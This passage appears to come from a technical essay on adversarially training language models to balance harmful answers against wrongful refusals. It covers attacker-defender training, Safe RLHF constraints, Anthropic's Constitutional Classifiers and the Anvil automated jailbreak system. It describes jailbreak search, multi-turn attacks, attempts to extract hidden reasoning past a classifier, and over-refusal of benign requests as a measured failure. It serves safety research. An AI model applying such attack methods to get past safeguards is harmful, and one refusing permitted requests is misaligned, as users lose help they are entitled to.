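Without the bonus, the attacker covered about a third of the attack types, but the defender still resisted most old attacks. Without replay, the attacker covered nearly every type, but the defender forgot much of what it had learned. The two versions had similar attack success rates on WildJailbreak, so a team using only that test could not have told which problem it had.

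A list of types isn't enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues gave MAGIC's attacker the same list without the bonus, attack success against the resulting defender barely changed, from 19.8% to 19.3%.

Counting the types an attacker uses can also overstate its variety. Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the types and MAGIC's used 46%. But DACE's attacks were spread unevenly across types, so the two attackers had similar entropy, equivalent to about 32 equally common types for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE's final archive was much more varied, equivalent to about 74.

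An attacker can get worse during training. Yu and colleagues tested attackers on four models that neither MAGIC nor DACE had used as an opponent. An untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average, compared with 14.3% for MAGIC's final attacker and 67.7% for DACE's. A team that tested MAGIC's attacker only against the defender it trained with could have seen more attacks fail and credited the defender with all of the improvement. Testing the attacker on other models helps show whether the defender got stronger or the attacker got weaker.

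All of DACE's attack types are single-message attacks. X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks, with ten strategies for each harmful behaviour, still succeeded on 79.1% of behaviours against the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with DACE. The rate was 94.9% for the original model and 85.4% for the one trained with MAGIC. The improvement suggests that some of the training carries over to longer conversations, but a team that expects multi-turn attacks should include them in the attacker's training.

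## Setting the balance and measuring the result

A team with valid and varied attacks still has to decide how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. No experiment can settle this, because it depends on what the product is for and who uses it. The team applies its decision in training through the share of harmful seeds, the weight on each error and the rule that combines the errors. After training, it has to check whether the model has the balance it wanted.

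### The share of harmful seeds and the weight on each error

Let h be the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and b the share of benign requests that the defender refuses. If a fraction p of the seeds is harmful, and the two errors lose the defender L_H and L_B points of reward, then:

average loss = p × L_H × h + (1 − p) × L_B × b

In Self-RedTeam, half the seeds are harmful and half are benign. A harmful answer loses 4 points and an over-refusal loses 2, so the average loss is 2h + b, where h is the rate of harmful answers on harmful seeds and b is the rate of over-refusals on benign ones. A rise of one percentage point in h therefore adds as much to the average loss as a rise of two in b. To weight the two errors equally, a team could halve the 4-point loss or use two benign seeds for every harmful one.

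The two changes can have different effects on training. If only 1% of the seeds were harmful and the penalty for a harmful answer were 99 times the penalty for an over-refusal, the formula would balance. But a batch of 100 requests would contain about one attack, so the defender would learn from few attacks, each with an outsized effect.

The training algorithm can also cancel the weights. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the defender's responses to a prompt are wrong. Right and wrong responses earn +2 and −2 if the prompt is harmful, and +2 and 0 if it is benign. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the extra weight on harmful answers is gone. For a defender that can't tell the two kinds of request apart, the break-even share of harmful requests moves from one third to one half. A team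 using this form of GRPO should set the balance through the mix of seeds, or use a version without the division.

### Adding the errors or capping one

The team can add the two errors together or put a limit k on one while reducing the other:

- **Weighted sum:** minimise w_H × h + w_B × b
- **Cap:** minimise b, subject to h ≤ k

A weighted sum fixes how much each kind of error counts relative to the other, but the team learns how many of each it got only after training. A cap is easier to explain ("no more than 5% of attacks may succeed"), but the defender gets no credit for doing better than the limit. A defender can also meet any cap on harmful answers by refusing everything, and a defender that can't reach the limit by telling harmful requests from harmless ones will have to refuse more.

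An early method of the capped kind came from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model with rewards from a second model that has learned people's preferences. Dai and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. From these judgments they trained a reward model, R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, which gives unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The language model then had to solve:

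maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

Here d adjusts how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, the method turns the problem into a single loss:

loss = −average R + λ × (average C + d)

This is a weighted sum in which the weight on harm, λ, rises during training while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it. Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. After the first round, the model handled most of the public safety prompts well, so the researchers attacked it by hand and added the prompts that worked. A capped method needs new attacks like these. If the attacker stops finding failures, the average cost falls, λ falls too, and training shifts towards helpfulness even though the model may be no safer against a better attacker.

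Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for a limit on the average harm score because the stricter condition was hard to train for. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can meet such a limit and still give unsafe answers. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The second answer is unsafe, but the extremely cautious first answer offsets it, so the average is −2.5 and meets a limit of zero.

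They tested this on a model that already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit made the model no safer. Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. Training with it reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Capping the attack success rate avoids this problem, because every safe answer counts as zero. But the harm can still be concentrated in one category. A model that fails on half the attacks in one of ten equally large categories, and on none in the others, has an attack success rate of 5%. Separate caps for the most dangerous categories would catch this.

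A cap in the training objective also doesn't guarantee that the finished model stays under it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF and instead bounds the probability that the model exceeds the cap. That bound still depends on the cost model and the prompts used to compute it.

### Why training need not match real traffic

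Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a product is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are benign. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of benign requests will refuse 999 of them, about ten for every harmful request it receives. If it also refuses 95 of the harmful ones, fewer than one refusal in eleven is correct.

Training on the same mix as this traffic would teach the defender almost nothing about attacks, because a model that answers everything would average 1.996 out of 2 under Self-RedTeam's reward. An even mix gives the defender many more failures to learn from.

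However, the even mix does change the balance. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful answer is V times as bad as a false refusal. The average loss is then 0.001 × V × h + 0.999 × b, which has the same balance as 2h + b when V is 1,998. A team that trains on an even mix with Self-RedTeam's payoffs is acting as if one harmful answer were about 2,000 times as bad as one false refusal. That ratio could be right for help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend for mild insults.

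The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same in training and in use. Most real benign requests are ordinary ones that no model would refuse, so b is usually much lower in use, and a team should measure it there.

What happens after a false alarm also matters. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method called self-assessment, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, that would mean about 13 false flags for each correct one. This would be terrible for a rule that refuses requests, but the assessments include a priority score for human review, so a false flag need not harm the user.

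### How Anthropic balances its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate from the model they protect. They monitor conversations and block those that seem to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution" of written rules about what is allowed.

An early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers resisted attacks well, but Anthropic found that it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the improved 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. For the 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and an extra computing cost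 of about 1%.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. Every conversation is first screened by a probe, a classifier that reads the protected model's activations and needs very little compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the conversation. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra compute but doesn't necessarily cause a refusal.

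In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their main classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This let them fairly compare how well different versions resisted attack. The method caps refusals instead of harm, and it is easy to apply to a classifier because moving the threshold doesn't require retraining.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
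|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The final system has the lowest rate of these per attempt, but one or two vulnerabilities would have given it the same rate as the two systems above it, so the counts are too small to rank the three. It also refused slightly more traffic than those two but used much less computation.

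Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an increase of 0.38 percentage points over the same model without classifiers. The second is the share of all requests that the new system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic. It includes correct flags, so the rate of false flags must be lower, but it excludes requests that Claude itself refuses. In the table, which uses the same measure for every system, the drop from the older system to the final one is about a third.

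An overall rate can also hide a problem for one group of users. With thresholds set to the same 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A chemist could therefore be refused much more often than the average user.

### What Anvil measures

Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each one adapts its attack to the replies it receives. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gave the company's automated red-teaming a harm objective, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty combined. The results in 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, suggest that Anthropic met this goal. Across 24 combinations of biological question and classifier, Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than people did in 23 and tied in the other.

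Anthropic also used Anvil to compare versions of a classifier that stops users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. It tested the versions in three ways:

| Test | Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of fixed attacks | Attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil against Opus 5.5 | Requests needed for half the sessions to succeed | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil against Fable 5.1 | Requests needed for half the sessions to succeed | 1,254 | 3,764 |
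| Real traffic, Opus 5 | Successful extractions | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic, Fable 5.1 | Successful extractions | 33.8% | 0% |

Anvil still got through, though it needed about three times as many requests. The replay test alone could have made the problem look nearly solved. Results on real traffic also improved, but Anthropic made other changes at the same time and doesn't credit all of the improvement to Anvil.

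None of these tests counts false refusals. A classifier that blocked every conversation would score perfectly on all three. A team using a system like Anvil to design safeguards therefore needs a separate limit on refusals, or the search could favour safeguards that just block more.

### An agent that had to improve both errors

In November 2026, Skye and Eam gave an AI agent a score to improve and limits to stay within. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had 12 hours to repair a copy of Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. The agent wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, checked the result and tried again, starting each time from the same damaged model.

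The score had five parts, covering harmful help, refusals of benign requests, the reasons given for refusing, useful help within the rules, and the choice of response. A version was ineligible, whatever its score, if it gave more harmful help than the damaged model or refused benign requests at a rate more than five points higher. The agent could test its versions repeatedly on 338 questions from XSTest and StrongREJECT. Another 337 questions from the same datasets were held out until it had chosen its final version. A separate model graded each question three times.

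| Held-out result | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Benign refusals | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The repaired model almost never gave harmful help and had by far the highest score, but it exceeded the five-point limit on benign refusals. The excess may be partly due to chance. The 348 judgments cover only 116 questions, each graded three times. If the three gradings usually agree, a true refusal rate anywhere from about 4% to 13% would fit the result, so checking a limit this tight requires a larger test.

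Whether the repaired model is better than the official one depends on how much weight harmful help and benign refusals each get. The repaired model's rate of harmful help is 3.8 points lower, but its rate of benign refusals is 4.9 points higher. The official model is therefore better if the two rates count equally, and the repaired one is better if harmful help counts at least 1.3 times as much. This choice of weights is hard to see in the combined score because the score has five parts.

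The held-out questions also came from the same two datasets as the development questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a harder check in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Their agents trained models to reduce failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in conversations over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three.

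### A procedure for measuring the result

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the claim means that the model did better on a set of tests someone built. The following procedure tests the models for both errors before and after training.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before training, write down what counts as harmful, which weights or caps will decide the result, and how many attempts each attacker gets. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the weights that favour the new model.
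2. **Run fresh adaptive attacks on harmful requests.** Let an attacker that took no part in training search separately against each model, with the same budget. The choice of attacker matters a great deal. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous system completed 75. Report the success rate per attempt and the share of harmful goals reached within the budget. Score whole conversations instead of single replies, as Oathout and colleagues do.
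3. **Search for refusals of benign requests.** Give a second attacker harmless seeds and reward it for provoking refusals, again separately for each model. People should check the successful requests, since some will turn out to be harmful. Oathout and colleagues also write one topic in four ways and check that the model's caution rises with the risk, which shows whether the model is reacting only to the topic.
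4. **Test ordinary use.** Measure refusals on a sample of real requests, and measure the quality of answers or the share of tasks completed.
5. **Use an independent judge.** It should not be the judge that supplied the training reward, because the defender may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Have people label a random sample of responses, along with those on which two judges disagree.
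6. **Report the results side by side.** Give every measure for both models, with the number of requests behind it. If a model refuses none of 250 benign requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a single refusal.

The attacker models must carry out attacks, which a commercial model may not do. When Anthropic left the usual safeguards on for the model running Anvil, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, most of them at the first request.

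### Why a fixed set of benign requests isn't enough

A fixed test samples only a few of the ways people might phrase a harmless request. Suppose a model refuses 0.2% of harmless requests, and the refused requests all share one unusual kind of phrasing. A random test of 250 harmless requests has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. An attacker rewarded for refusals can find a phrasing that brings the model closer to refusing, then try similar ones.

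The defender's weak points also change during training, and an older test may miss the new ones, as XSTest did for AdvGame's Llama model. A new search after training can find mistakes the model has learned during it, whereas replaying the refusals an attacker found before training only shows whether the model has fixed its old mistakes.

The sample of ordinary traffic, not the attacker's success rate, measures how often users will be refused. An attacker that provokes refusals on 20% of its seeds has shown that those refusals exist, but people may rarely write such requests.

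### Two models whose ranking depends on the weights

Here are invented results for an original model and two versions trained from it:

| Measure | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks that succeed | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Adversarial benign requests refused | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Ordinary benign requests refused | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 80% | 79% | 80% |

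If the first two rows count equally, A's errors total 24 points and B's total 18, so B is better. If a successful attack counts three times as much as a refusal, the totals are 32 for A and 38 for B, so A is better. The models tie when a successful attack counts twice as much, which is the ratio in Self-RedTeam's reward with an even mix. Only A meets a 5% cap on successful attacks, and only B meets a 10% cap on refusals of adversarial benign requests.

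The comparison changes again with real traffic. Out of 100,000 ordinary requests, of which 100 are harmful, A would give 4 harmful answers and refuse about 500 benign requests. B would give 10 harmful answers and refuse about 100 benign requests. Choosing A prevents 6 harmful answers but adds about 400 false refusals, so A is better only if one harmful answer is at least 67 times as bad as one false refusal. This assumes that every harmful request is as well disguised as the attacker's. If most are plain requests that both models refuse, A prevents fewer harmful answers, and each would have to be more than 67 times as bad as a false refusal to justify choosing A.
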